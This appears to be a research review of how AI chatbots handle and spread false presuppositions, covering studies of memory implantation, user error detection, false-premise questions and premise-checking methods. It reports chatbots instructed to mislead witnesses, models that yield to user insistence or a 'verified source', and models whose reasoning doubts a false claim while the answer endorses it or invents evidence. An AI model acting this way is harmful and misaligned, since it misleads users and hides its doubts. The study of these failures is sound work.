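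One participant instead replied to the tattoo question that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. This "Hey, wait a minute" objection is the appropriate response to a false presupposition. The chatbot answered that the reply did not match its records, and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one. By then the tattoo was the topic of the conversation, so an unnoticed presupposition can't explain this false memory.

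### What people remembered

After another short break, everyone answered direct questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any answer above 4 to a question about a planted detail counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 answered the same questions again.

| Group | False memories right away | A week later | Confidence right away (0 to 3) | A week later |
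|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The percentages are averages over the five planted details, so 36.4% means that people in the GPT-4 group falsely remembered an average of 1.82 details each. Flam's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* misreports this as about a third of them remembering a car.

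Right after the questioning, the GPT-4 group had significantly more false memories than any other group. A week later, its score had hardly changed but the survey group's had risen, and the difference between them was no longer significant (p = .15). The GPT-4 group still differed significantly only from the control group. The often-quoted figure that the chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the survey therefore applies only to the first test.

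The control group's score nearly doubled over the week, although they never saw the misleading questions. But they had taken the first memory test, which had questions about a car, a backpack and a tattoo. Some may have remembered these things a week later without remembering where they had come across them.

This also complicates the comparison with Loftus's original study. After a week, the survey group's average was exactly the same as the one she found for presupposed details. But the control group scored more than twice as high as her group that was never asked about the details, and the survey group's lead over the control group was not significant (p = .09).

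The confidence scores are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer, so every false memory should score at least 1. Averages below 1 are possible only if other answers were counted as zeros. A group with more false memories would then have a higher average even if its members were no more confident in each one. Confidence in correct memories was about the same in all four groups.

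People with less chatbot experience formed more false memories, and so did people more familiar with AI in general. Chan and colleagues suggest that the second group knew about AI but not about how chatbots go wrong. This explanation is a guess, and the two results are odd enough together that they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### Presupposition, feedback, repetition or conversation

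Each group differed from the one before it by one added ingredient, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes.

| Step | What was added | Change in false memories right away | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control to survey | questions with false presuppositions | +10.8 points | .006 |
| Survey to scripted chatbot | a chat with a "police" chatbot | +5.2 points | .59 |
| Scripted to GPT-4 chatbot | comments on the answers | +9.6 points | .04 |

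Only the first step bears on presupposition, and it doesn't isolate the effect of presupposing a detail. All the questioned groups got the planted details as presuppositions. Nobody read a plain statement such as "The robbers came by car", and no group was first asked directly whether there was a car, as one was in Loftus's study. The 10.8 points are the effect of presupposing a false detail compared with not mentioning it at all. A plain statement might have had a smaller or larger effect.

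The conversational setting alone seems to have mattered little, though with 50 people in each group the study could have missed a small effect. Chatbots can also help witnesses. In Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who witnessed a mock crime and gave their first account to a chatbot remembered more in a later interview with a person.

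The comments made a clear difference, but they combined several things: they confirmed the answer, repeated the false detail, added other invented details and sometimes appealed to police records or to what other people had seen. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirmation and repetition each increased false memories. Their own experiment can't separate the two effects. That would require one group that heard only "correct" and another that heard the detail again without being told whether it was right.

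In an interview for The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus called slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory. She also said that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept a claim, true or false. The witness study supports her point about feedback better than her point about questions.

The chatbot's authority may also have contributed. Dodd and Bradshaw's participants discounted details from a guilty driver's lawyer, but a police chatbot that mentions its records has no obvious motive to mislead. People who weren't sure what they had seen had some reason to defer to it.

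### False details in a discussion of an article

In *Slip Through the Chat*, the same research group (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to everyday chatbot use. They had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. There were five groups of 36. One did nothing further, two read an AI summary of the article, and two discussed it with a chatbot. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other a misleading one. The model was GPT-4o, also from OpenAI.

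Participants then saw 15 points, ten real and five false, and said whether each had been in the article, with "unsure" as a third option. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the study, reports that their rate of false memories was 2.92 times that of people who only read the article.

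The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be true if the average rose, but not significantly, which can easily happen with 36 people in a group.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. In the witness study, confidence in correct memories had not changed. Perhaps a discussion that mixes true and false points makes people doubt both, but the two studies used such different material that this is speculative. There was no later test, so nobody knows whether these false memories would have lasted a week.

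In the blog post's example, the chatbot was discussing the shoplifting article with a participant. It mentioned "rumors" that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. The blogger argues that anyone who starts thinking about this question has already accepted the false premise.

That is too strong, because the sentence states only that there are rumours, and a person can discuss privacy at length without believing them. "There are rumours that" doesn't presuppose what follows, unlike "people have realised that". But the closing question steers the conversation away from whether the grants are a pretext, so a participant who doubts that they are has to change the subject to say so. The claim is in the background because it is not at issue, even though it isn't presupposed.

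The memory test also measured whether participants remembered where a claim came from, not whether they believed it. A participant who said the surveillance claim was in the article had confused two sources, but might have thought the claim was nonsense. Another might have believed it and correctly remembered that it came from the chatbot.

*Slip Through the Chat* doesn't isolate the effect of presupposition either. It varied whether the AI was honest and whether it wrote a summary or held a discussion, but it didn't compare presupposed falsehoods with the same falsehoods stated outright. A discussion also differs from a summary in more than one way, because the chatbot can return to a false point and fit it to what the person has just written.

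In both studies, the researchers told the model to mislead people. Errors in ordinary AI answers are mostly unintended, and a chatbot without those instructions will not necessarily defend a false detail, such as a tattoo, when someone questions it.

### Which errors users notice

People who use a chatbot to learn something can check its answers, which the witnesses could not, but they still miss most of the errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), participants worked through practice problems with a chatbot and could report any faulty reply by pressing a button under it. They could use an online textbook and search engines, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems. On average they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News, the news service of the university where the research was done. Some may have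 noticed errors without reporting them, though the bonus should have limited this.

Small errors are harder to notice than large ones, as with Moses and Nixon. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people detected 25% of minor fabrications by a language model and 48% of major ones. A warning raised these figures modestly, to 32% and 57%.

Users' own accounts suggest why. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users said they had come across hallucinations (false but plausible output). Of these, 58% said the main sign was poor content quality, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. Another 5% relied on intuition or common sense.

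A false aside in an otherwise good answer gives no such sign. If a paragraph about Marie Curie's research is clear and otherwise accurate but mentions "her native Vienna", readers can't detect the error from the quality of the paragraph. The users in the survey could also describe only the errors they had caught, so their answers are of little help in spotting the rest, if the rest can be spotted at all. A further 14% didn't know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

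Many people decide whether to check an answer by how it strikes them. About half of the users in the survey said they verified answers selectively, and one explained that they did so only when an answer seemed "wrong or unclear". This is a sensible way to save time, but people who do it won't look up an error unless it makes them suspicious.

Knowing the subject helps people notice false details. Most of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar topics. They may have overestimated themselves, since they couldn't count the errors they hadn't noticed.

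*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one invented detail, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the detail. One error is very little evidence, but these doctors had the relevant knowledge and a duty to correct the text, and most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject have neither.

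The way a chatbot writes can also make errors easier to catch. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up to *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, found that people noticed more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot was less wordy. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, people were less likely to adopt wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed.

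None of these user studies tested the same error both as the main point of a sentence and in an aside. The comparison of minor and major fabrications comes closest, but an error's size is separate from its position. "Marie Curie was born in Vienna" makes a small error the main point, while "Marie Curie, who was born on the Moon, won two Nobel Prizes" puts a much larger one in an aside. Baker and Wagner's experiments with human-written sentences are still the best available evidence of how position affects readers of AI answers.

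## False premises in questions that AI answers take over

Outside experiments, a false detail in a chatbot's answer often comes from the user. For example, a user might ask why a minister resigned when she is in fact still in office, and the chatbot might reply that she resigned because she lost a dispute over the budget.

The question was why she resigned, so the dispute is the new information in this reply, and the resignation is taken for granted even though it is in the main clause. A bare "No" would challenge only the reason. Anyone who wanted to challenge the resignation itself would need to say something like "Hey, wait a minute, she never resigned."

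A false-premise question presupposes something untrue. An inherited error is a false premise that an answer takes over from the question, while an introduced error is one that the model adds itself. The reply about the minister contains both, because it accepts a resignation that never happened and gives a cause for it, which the model had to invent.

When an AI answer repeats a false premise from a question, the person who asked is poorly placed to notice. Someone who asks why a minister resigned usually believes that she did. Most participants in the Moses experiments knew the right answer and could in principle have used it to catch the error, but here the reader already believes the false premise. The answer also contains no conflicting statement like the ones that helped Glenberg's students.

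An answer that accepts a question's false premise may strengthen the asker's belief in it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who thinks that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary says "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Chatbot users could easily draw the same conclusion about a chatbot, although Lachenmaier and colleagues tested only models. Someone who read the answer without having asked the question would be more likely to notice the error.

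### How many questions have a false premise

The most recent estimate comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They randomly sampled 500 messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. One of them then labeled 100 of these, skipping any that weren't in English, weren't really questions or were impossible to judge without expert knowledge. About 13% of the 100 questions had a false premise. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 8% to 21%.

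The labels are uncertain too. A second person labelled each question and agreed with the first 85% of the time, so they disagreed on about 15 questions, more than ended up in the false-premise group. Two people who each labelled a random 13% of the questions as false-premise would agree about 77% of the time. Many premises are also debatable. For example, the premise of "Why do cats hate water?" is true of most cats but not all.

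Earlier collections had a higher share of such questions. Wang and colleagues cite 21% from a 2021 study by Najoung Kim and colleagues, and 25% from CREPE, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The higher share on that forum is unsurprising, because people go there with things that puzzle them, and some things are puzzling because they aren't true. The WildChat figure may be too low for specialised subjects, because Wang and colleagues skipped questions that needed expertise. They expect more false premises where laypeople ask about medicine or law.

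### Two tests with German politics

In 2025 a group at Bielefeld University published two studies of how language models respond to false premises. Both tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B with yes-or-no questions in German. People judged whether each reply accepted the false premise, rejected it or was too vague to classify.

Lachenmaier and colleagues built their questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website where voters compare their views with the stated positions of the parties. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD opposed permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD supports such controls. Llama-3-8B replied that it was difficult to say what voters thought, but that there were signs many were angry about the AfD's opposition. The answer included a caveat about voters' views but no correction of the false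 premise.

Sieker and colleagues instead asked the models about politicians who had supposedly appeared at a rival party's conference, for example whether the audience applauded after one of them gave a speech there. The table shows how often each model took over or rejected the premise; the remaining replies were vague.

| Model | Party positions: took over | Party positions: rejected | Rival conferences: took over | Rival conferences: rejected |
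|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 38.1% | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 20.7% | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 10.4% | 91.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o did far better with the conferences, probably because Sieker and colleagues deliberately made those premises implausible. Plausibility also made a large difference within their study. GPT-4o took over 18.1% of the premises about likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 1.9% of those about unlikely ones, such as performing karaoke. It also took over more premises when the two parties were politically close: 19.6% for the Left and the centre-left SPD, compared with 4.6% for the Left and the AfD. People similarly miss the error when a question says that Moses took the animals on the ark, but notice it when the question names Nixon instead.

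The type of presupposition trigger mattered less. The next table shows how often the two better models took over a premise with each type.

| Trigger | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factive verb ("resent", "regret") | 13.8% | 50.5% |
| Clause of time ("after he gave a speech") | 9.8% | 43.5% |
| Interaction particle | 9.4% | 67.4% |
| Other time phrase ("during his speech") | 7.0% | 56.3% |
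| Change-of-state verb ("stop") | 6.4% | 44.0% |
| Possessive | 5.6% | 43.8% |
| Quantifier | 4.2% | 49.3% |

The hardest triggers were different for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, and trigger type had no significant effect of its own on how often either model took over a premise. The trigger's context made no clear difference for GPT-4o, which took over 10.0% of premises in plain questions, 9.0% in negated ones and 10.8% in those with a word like "possibly". For Llama-3-8B the figures were 52.9%, 50.7% and 46.1%, a small but statistically significant difference. So these models take over a false premise mainly because it is believable, and whether the trigger is "after" or "regret" matters little.

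### Why a model may not correct what it can answer

A model that has learned nothing about a party's position can't correct a false premise about it. To find out how far this explains the results, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked each model directly about each position, three times in the form "Is it true that the party is in favour of ...?" and three times with "not in favour". Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected a false premise about that position in all three of its replies only 53% of the time.

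One possible reason is a tendency to agree. GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer to a direct question was "yes", but only 63.6% when it was "no". Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this with how people avoid contradicting each other to save face. The comparison is reasonable, but a simple bias towards answering "yes" would produce the same figures without any imitation of politeness.

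Another possible reason is that models tend to reply to the main point. Kim and Misra measured this with sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous". Their method has four steps:

1. Split the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. Have the model write replies to each half, and keep the ten most probable for each.
3. Put the original sentence back together.
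4. Calculate how probable the model finds each reply after the full sentence, averaged over the reply's length so that short replies have no advantage. Then compare every reply about the pasta with every reply about the fame.

This gives 100 comparisons per sentence, and the score is the share in which the reply about the main clause is more probable. The replies come from the model itself, which avoids the risk that an experimenter writing one reply of each kind would accidentally make one sound more natural.

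The main clause also comes last, so a model might favour it only because it is more recent. To check this, Kim and Misra ran the same test on "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both halves are main points. The preference for the last part was stronger in the sentence with the aside, so recency can't explain all of it. The preference was stronger still in models with extra training in following instructions, which is how developers turn a language model into a chatbot.

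In a second experiment, every reply began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute!" The models favoured the main clause less after "Hey, wait a minute!", though they still favoured it overall. The opening had this effect only for sentences with an aside, as expected if the models respond to the difference between main point and background.

If large chatbots behave the same way, they will normally answer the "why" without questioning whether the resignation happened. This is an inference, because Kim and Misra tested only small models (Llama-3-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 7 billion parameters), and only on clauses set off by commas in the middle of a sentence. None of the sentences was a question, and nothing in them was known to be false. The experiment shows what the models tend to talk about, which only partly determines whether they correct an error.

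### Reasoning models and more insistent questions

Newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to examine a premise first. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether this helps. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, the levels were roughly these:

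- **Neutral:** Can you verify whether it is east of the Nile?
- **Mild:** It has come to my attention that it is; can you tell me more?
- **Firm:** It is widely accepted that it is; can you give further evidence?
- **Request:** I have found credible sources for this; could you help me write an article confirming it?
- **Demand:** Compile a comprehensive report confirming it.

The table shows how often each model's answer disagreed with a false claim when reasoning was switched on. For GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5 Mini, the figures are for the medium setting.

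| Model | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Request | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 77.9% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |

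Sathyanathan and colleagues report that the models failed to challenge 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false presuppositions. Those averages include neutral requests, which presuppose nothing; without them, the range is 29% to 47% for the same two models.

The neutral column also shows how often the answers fail when the question doesn't presuppose the claim. When the user simply asked for a check, the answers failed to dispute 15% to 21% of the false claims. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the firm wording added about 8 percentage points to its neutral rate, and the demand for a report added 25. But a demand for a report confirming a claim is also an instruction, and a model may follow it without taking the claim for granted. The mild and firm levels are closer to an ordinary false-premise question, though they too make the claim the topic of the request, whereas "Why did she resign?" mentions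 its premise, that she resigned, only in passing.

Insistence also made the models more likely to agree with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 80.3% of these at the neutral level and 91.4% when the user demanded a report. Part of the change is therefore a general shift towards agreement.

Reasoning helped somewhat. Averaged over the five levels, it raised the share of false claims that the models disputed from 68.6% to 73.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54.7% to 67.2% for Qwen 3 8B. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers by GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B that supported false claims. In 57% of these cases, the written reasoning expressed some doubt but the answer endorsed the claim anyway, so a user who saw only the final answer would not see the doubt. In 43%, the reasoning left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% the model made up evidence.

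All of these tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Wang and colleagues later gave a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, false-premise questions without any warning. A judging model gave the lowest rating to answers that reinforced or ignored the false premise. Gemini 3 Flash received that rating on 15% of the questions in a collection of search-engine queries, 26% of those in CREPE and 69% of those in Cancer-Myth, a set of questions based on common myths about cancer. In one Cancer-Myth question, someone asks about guide-dog breeders for a nephew with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, assuming that he will lose his sight.

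Combining these rates with the WildChat estimate gives a rough idea of how often AI answers leave a false premise uncorrected. If 13% of questions have a false premise and Gemini 3 Flash fails to correct 26% of those, the error remains in about 3 answers in 100. The other two rates give about 2 and 9 in 100. None of the three collections is a sample of what people ask chatbots, so the true figure could be outside this range.

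### When the claim comes with a source

A false claim can also reach a model through a web page or document it consults. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated them with a note that attributed a different answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Those models were GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-26B and two versions of OLMo. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

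When the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert, most of the models followed it less often. Training a model to reject users' false claims may therefore not make it better at rejecting false claims in its sources. However, the note stated the false answer openly, so the experiment shows deference to a source but did not test presupposition. A source that mentions a false detail in passing might have either more or less influence.

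Kumar and Chopra also ran longer conversations in which a user kept insisting on a false premise. Of the conversations in which the model rejected the premise at first, OLMo-3.1-32B later gave in in 25%, GPT-OSS-20B in 39%, Qwen3.5-27B in 45%, OLMo-2-32B in 46% and Gemma-4-26B in 58%. In studies that look at a single reply, like the two on German politics, all of these conversations would have counted as successes.

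### The cost of checking every premise

One remedy is to make the model check a question's premises before it answers. In a common method, the model lists what the question presupposes, judges each item true or false, and then writes an answer that corrects anything false. Wang and colleagues compared several such methods with letting the model answer directly. Across different models and sets of questions, the methods that caught more false premises generally also made the model object to more true ones.

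The judging stage is the weak point. Given premises from Cancer-Myth questions and no reference material, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. With reasoning switched on, it rejected 98 of the false ones and accepted 25 of the true ones. It did better overall on simple facts from a public database about people and things, rejecting 277 of 300 false premises and accepting 222 of 300 true ones. Web search raised these figures only slightly, to 281 and 229.

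These error rates matter more because most premises are true. Suppose 100 questions contain one premise each, and 13 of those premises are false. At the Cancer-Myth rates, Gemini 3 Flash would correctly object to about 12 questions and wrongly object to about 58. Even at the better rates for simple facts, it would make about 23 wrong objections for every 12 correct ones. Wang and colleagues think the models reject whatever they can't confirm. That would explain the poor result on cancer questions, which often include personal details that no reference work could confirm.

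To compare whole answers, Wang and colleagues scored them from 1 to 5. On false-premise questions, 5 means that the answer clearly corrects the premise and 1 that it reinforces or ignores it. On ordinary questions, 5 means that the answer treats the question as normal and 1 that it wrongly objects. If F is the average score on false-premise questions and T the average on ordinary ones, the expected score is

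0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

because about 13% of real questions have a false premise. For Gemini 3 Flash answering Cancer-Myth questions directly, F is 2.19 and T is 5.00, so the result is 0.28 + 4.35 = 4.63. The table gives the same calculation for other methods, all without reference material.

| Method | F | T | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Decide first whether the question has a false premise | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
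| List the premises and check each one | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Deciding first gains 2.51 points on false-premise questions but loses 3.79 on ordinary ones, which are nearly seven times as common. It would overtake direct answering only if about 60% of all questions had a false premise. Benchmarks in which at least half the questions have false premises can therefore give good scores to a method that would annoy most users. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on false-premise questions about cancer and ordinary questions about other subjects. The model then objected to every ordinary cancer question in the test.

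Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is the best method overall. In this comparison, though, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does just as well. It does better than answering directly when more than about 12% of questions have a false premise, but the estimate that 13% of real questions have one is too rough to show whether the true share is above that threshold.

The scoring also favours direct answers because an answer to an ordinary question earns full marks if it doesn't object to the question, whether or not it is correct. A model that never questioned any premise would score 1 on false-premise questions and 5 on ordinary ones, for an expected score of 4.48. That is only 0.15 below Gemini 3 Flash's direct answers, which corrected the premise in about three out of ten false-premise questions.

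Finally, the formula gives equal weight to points lost on either kind of question. An unnecessary objection wastes a user's time or may cast doubt on something true that a doctor has said, while leaving a myth about cancer uncorrected could lead someone to refuse treatment. Deciding first would match direct answering only if a point on false-premise questions were worth about ten times as much as a point on ordinary ones. The prompt tuned on both kinds does at least as well as direct answering even with equal weights.

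## How often AI answers put errors in the background

No published study appears to have counted how many of the errors in AI answers are in the background. Some researchers have measured how often AI answers contain errors, and others have compared the grammar of AI prose with that of human prose.

The gap matters most for introduced errors, which a model adds itself. Errors inherited from the question tend to stay in the background, as they were in the question, but an introduced error can appear anywhere. Suppose someone asks what Marie Curie studied in Paris, without mentioning her birthplace. A model could wrongly assert that she was born in Vienna, as in "Curie was born in Vienna and studied physics in Paris", or presuppose it, as in "After leaving her native Vienna, Curie studied physics in Paris".

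The share of errors in the background depends on how many claims are there and how often those claims are wrong. Let b be the share of all claims that are in the background, e_b the error rate among those claims, and e_m the error rate among main points. Then:

share of errors in the background = b × e_b / (b × e_b + (1 − b) × e_m)

Suppose 40% of claims are in the background. If background claims and main points are wrong equally often, 40% of the errors are in the background too. If background claims are wrong half as often as main points, the share falls to 25%, and if they are wrong twice as often, it rises to 57%. Background claims could be wrong less often because writers often presuppose familiar facts, which models probably get right more often. They could also be wrong more often, because a model may add a detail in passing that it has learned poorly.

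### Error counts without positions

The best count of errors in real conversations comes from Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They selected 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers, from a public collection of a million chats from April to August 2023. They excluded topics where correctness is hard to judge, such as stories and computer code, and chose conversations that represented the remaining topics. Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%).

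Only 157 of the 251 answers with these errors conflict with known facts, which is about 20% of all answers. Another 85 conflict with the user's request, such as a reply that describes amphetamine when the user asked how to make it. The remaining 9 contradict themselves or the earlier conversation.

The labels show whether an answer contains an error and which of the three types it is. They don't show which words are wrong, so they can't show whether the error was a main point or an aside. The answers averaged about 100 words, which is room for many claims. They came from 25 models in use in 2023, so the 31.4% is a poor guide to how often current models make errors.

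Someone could still label the position of each error in the 157 answers with factual errors. If each answer contained one error and 40% of the errors were in the background, the 95% interval would run from about 32% to 48%. That would be a rough but useful estimate for old models.

Other datasets mark the exact words that are wrong. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) describes a detector that labels each piece of a text as hallucinated or not, and tests it on summaries and on texts generated from data. With such markings, an annotator wouldn't have to find the error, but would still have to read the sentence to see whether the error is in the background. In both replies about Curie, the marked word would be "Vienna", although it belongs to a main point in one and a presupposition in the other.

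Researchers rarely divide errors into kinds. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 conference papers on hallucination and found that most report a single overall error rate. It recommends separating confident errors from answers that express uncertainty, and errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from those that don't. Neither distinction concerns where in a sentence the error is. The paper calls an error that rewording can correct a "semantic illusion", after the Moses question, although it uses the term for a mistake made by the model, not the reader.

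### Errors in machine-written summaries

The closest we have to a direct measurement is a study of summaries rather than chatbot answers. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) examines 3,138 sentences from machine-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Annotators had already labelled the errors in each sentence.

Zhong and Litman used a program to split each summary into units, roughly clauses, and link them according to Rhetorical Structure Theory. In this theory, the more important of two linked units is the nucleus and the supporting one is the satellite. In "Curie studied in Paris because the university in Warsaw did not admit women", the "because" clause is the satellite.

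Zhong and Litman found that 62% of the single-unit sentences that contained an error were satellites. They give no matching figure for correct sentences, which could also be 62%, so the result doesn't show that errors are concentrated in the background. The sample is also small, as their other figures imply that only about 52 single-unit sentences contained errors, and that 23 of these had grammatical errors, not false claims.

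A more basic problem is that these satellites are whole sentences. "Marie Curie was born in Vienna" can be a satellite if it only supports a previous sentence about her career, but the false birthplace is still the main point of the sentence, and a plain "No" would deny it. The 62% is therefore about how important a sentence is to the text, not where in the sentence the error is.

Zhong and Litman scored how central each sentence was to its summary and found that sentences with errors were significantly less central than those without (p < .001). The difference was largest for grammatical errors and wrongly linked sentences, but it was also significant for wrong people or things. It was not significant for wrong circumstances, such as dates, though there were only 13 of these errors. So errors in long summaries seem to be more common in the less important sentences. Baker and Anderson's participants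 found fewer contradictions in details than in main ideas, which suggests that readers may check less important sentences less.

Sentences with errors were also less likely to consist of a single unit (about 16%, compared with 23% of correct sentences). This difference could arise even if subordinate clauses are as accurate as main clauses, because a longer sentence makes more claims and so has more chances to contain an error. Only a count of individual claims could show whether subordinate clauses are less accurate.

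Zhong and Litman also studied short news summaries, with mixed results. Of 31 errors that contradicted the source article, 18 were in satellites, often ones that attribute a statement to someone, such as "Mr. Watkins said". That phrase is grammatically a main clause, like "I think" in "I think she's coming tomorrow", so a satellite is not always subordinate. Errors that added information missing from the source were mostly in nuclei. These added errors are more like the introduced errors in chatbot answers, which often have no source text to contradict, so this result gives no reason to expect introduced errors mainly in the background.

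### How much of AI prose is in the background

AI answers with many background claims would have many background errors, even if those claims were no less accurate than the main points. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, counted presuppositions in AI text. In February 2024 they had ChatGPT-4 write eight political speeches in French and Italian, in the roles of Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein. Each prompt gave the opening lines of a real speech and asked for a continuation about immigration or the European Union.

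Garassino and colleagues compared the ChatGPT speeches with eight real speeches by the same politicians. They counted "potentially manipulative" presuppositions, which present questionable or possibly false content as already agreed. The ChatGPT speeches had more of them per 1,000 words than the real speeches.

Many of these were change-of-state verbs in stock phrases, such as a call to build "a stronger, more welcoming, and more united France and Europe". This phrase presupposes that France and Europe could be more united, a claim that is hard to mark as true or false. Six such verbs appeared 17 times in the speeches written for Schlein and twice in her real speeches, even though the real ones were longer.

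Definite descriptions showed the opposite pattern and were less common in the AI speeches. The politicians used 77 potentially manipulative ones in about 43,000 characters (1.8 per 1,000), and ChatGPT used 33 in about 30,000 (1.1 per 1,000). This type of presupposition has misled people in experiments, where definite descriptions were used for Loftus's school bus and the combs in the Italian study.

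The study provides little evidence about how often factual answers contain background errors. Garassino and colleagues did not check whether the presuppositions were true, and their prompts asked the model to imitate politicians at a rally, who presuppose a great deal. Even the comparison with politicians is tentative, because it uses only eight speeches from one old model.

Larger studies have counted grammatical constructions that often carry background claims. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with how the original texts continued. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations 2.1 times as often.

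A participial clause can add an aside, as in one of the GPT-4o sentences, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". A nominalisation turns a verb or adjective into a noun and can presuppose an event, like "the approval of the superbonus" in the tweet study. But not every nominalisation adds a background claim. Reinhart and colleagues also counted "pollution" in a sentence about schemes that could reduce it, and the existence of pollution hardly needs checking.

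The habit seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Versions of Llama 3 without this training used both constructions about as often as people did, while the trained versions used them much more often.

Other comparisons only partly agree. In a sample of 25,000 sentences from news text, *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found 6,721 relative clauses in AI text and 4,929 in human text. The AI text had fewer participial clauses, 1,116 against 1,736. The count of relative clauses doesn't show how many were asides, because it also includes clauses that only identify which thing is meant. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more adverbial clauses in scientific text that language models had modified. Some adverbial clauses, such as "after she left her native Vienna", presuppose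 that something happened, but others, such as "if it rains", do not.

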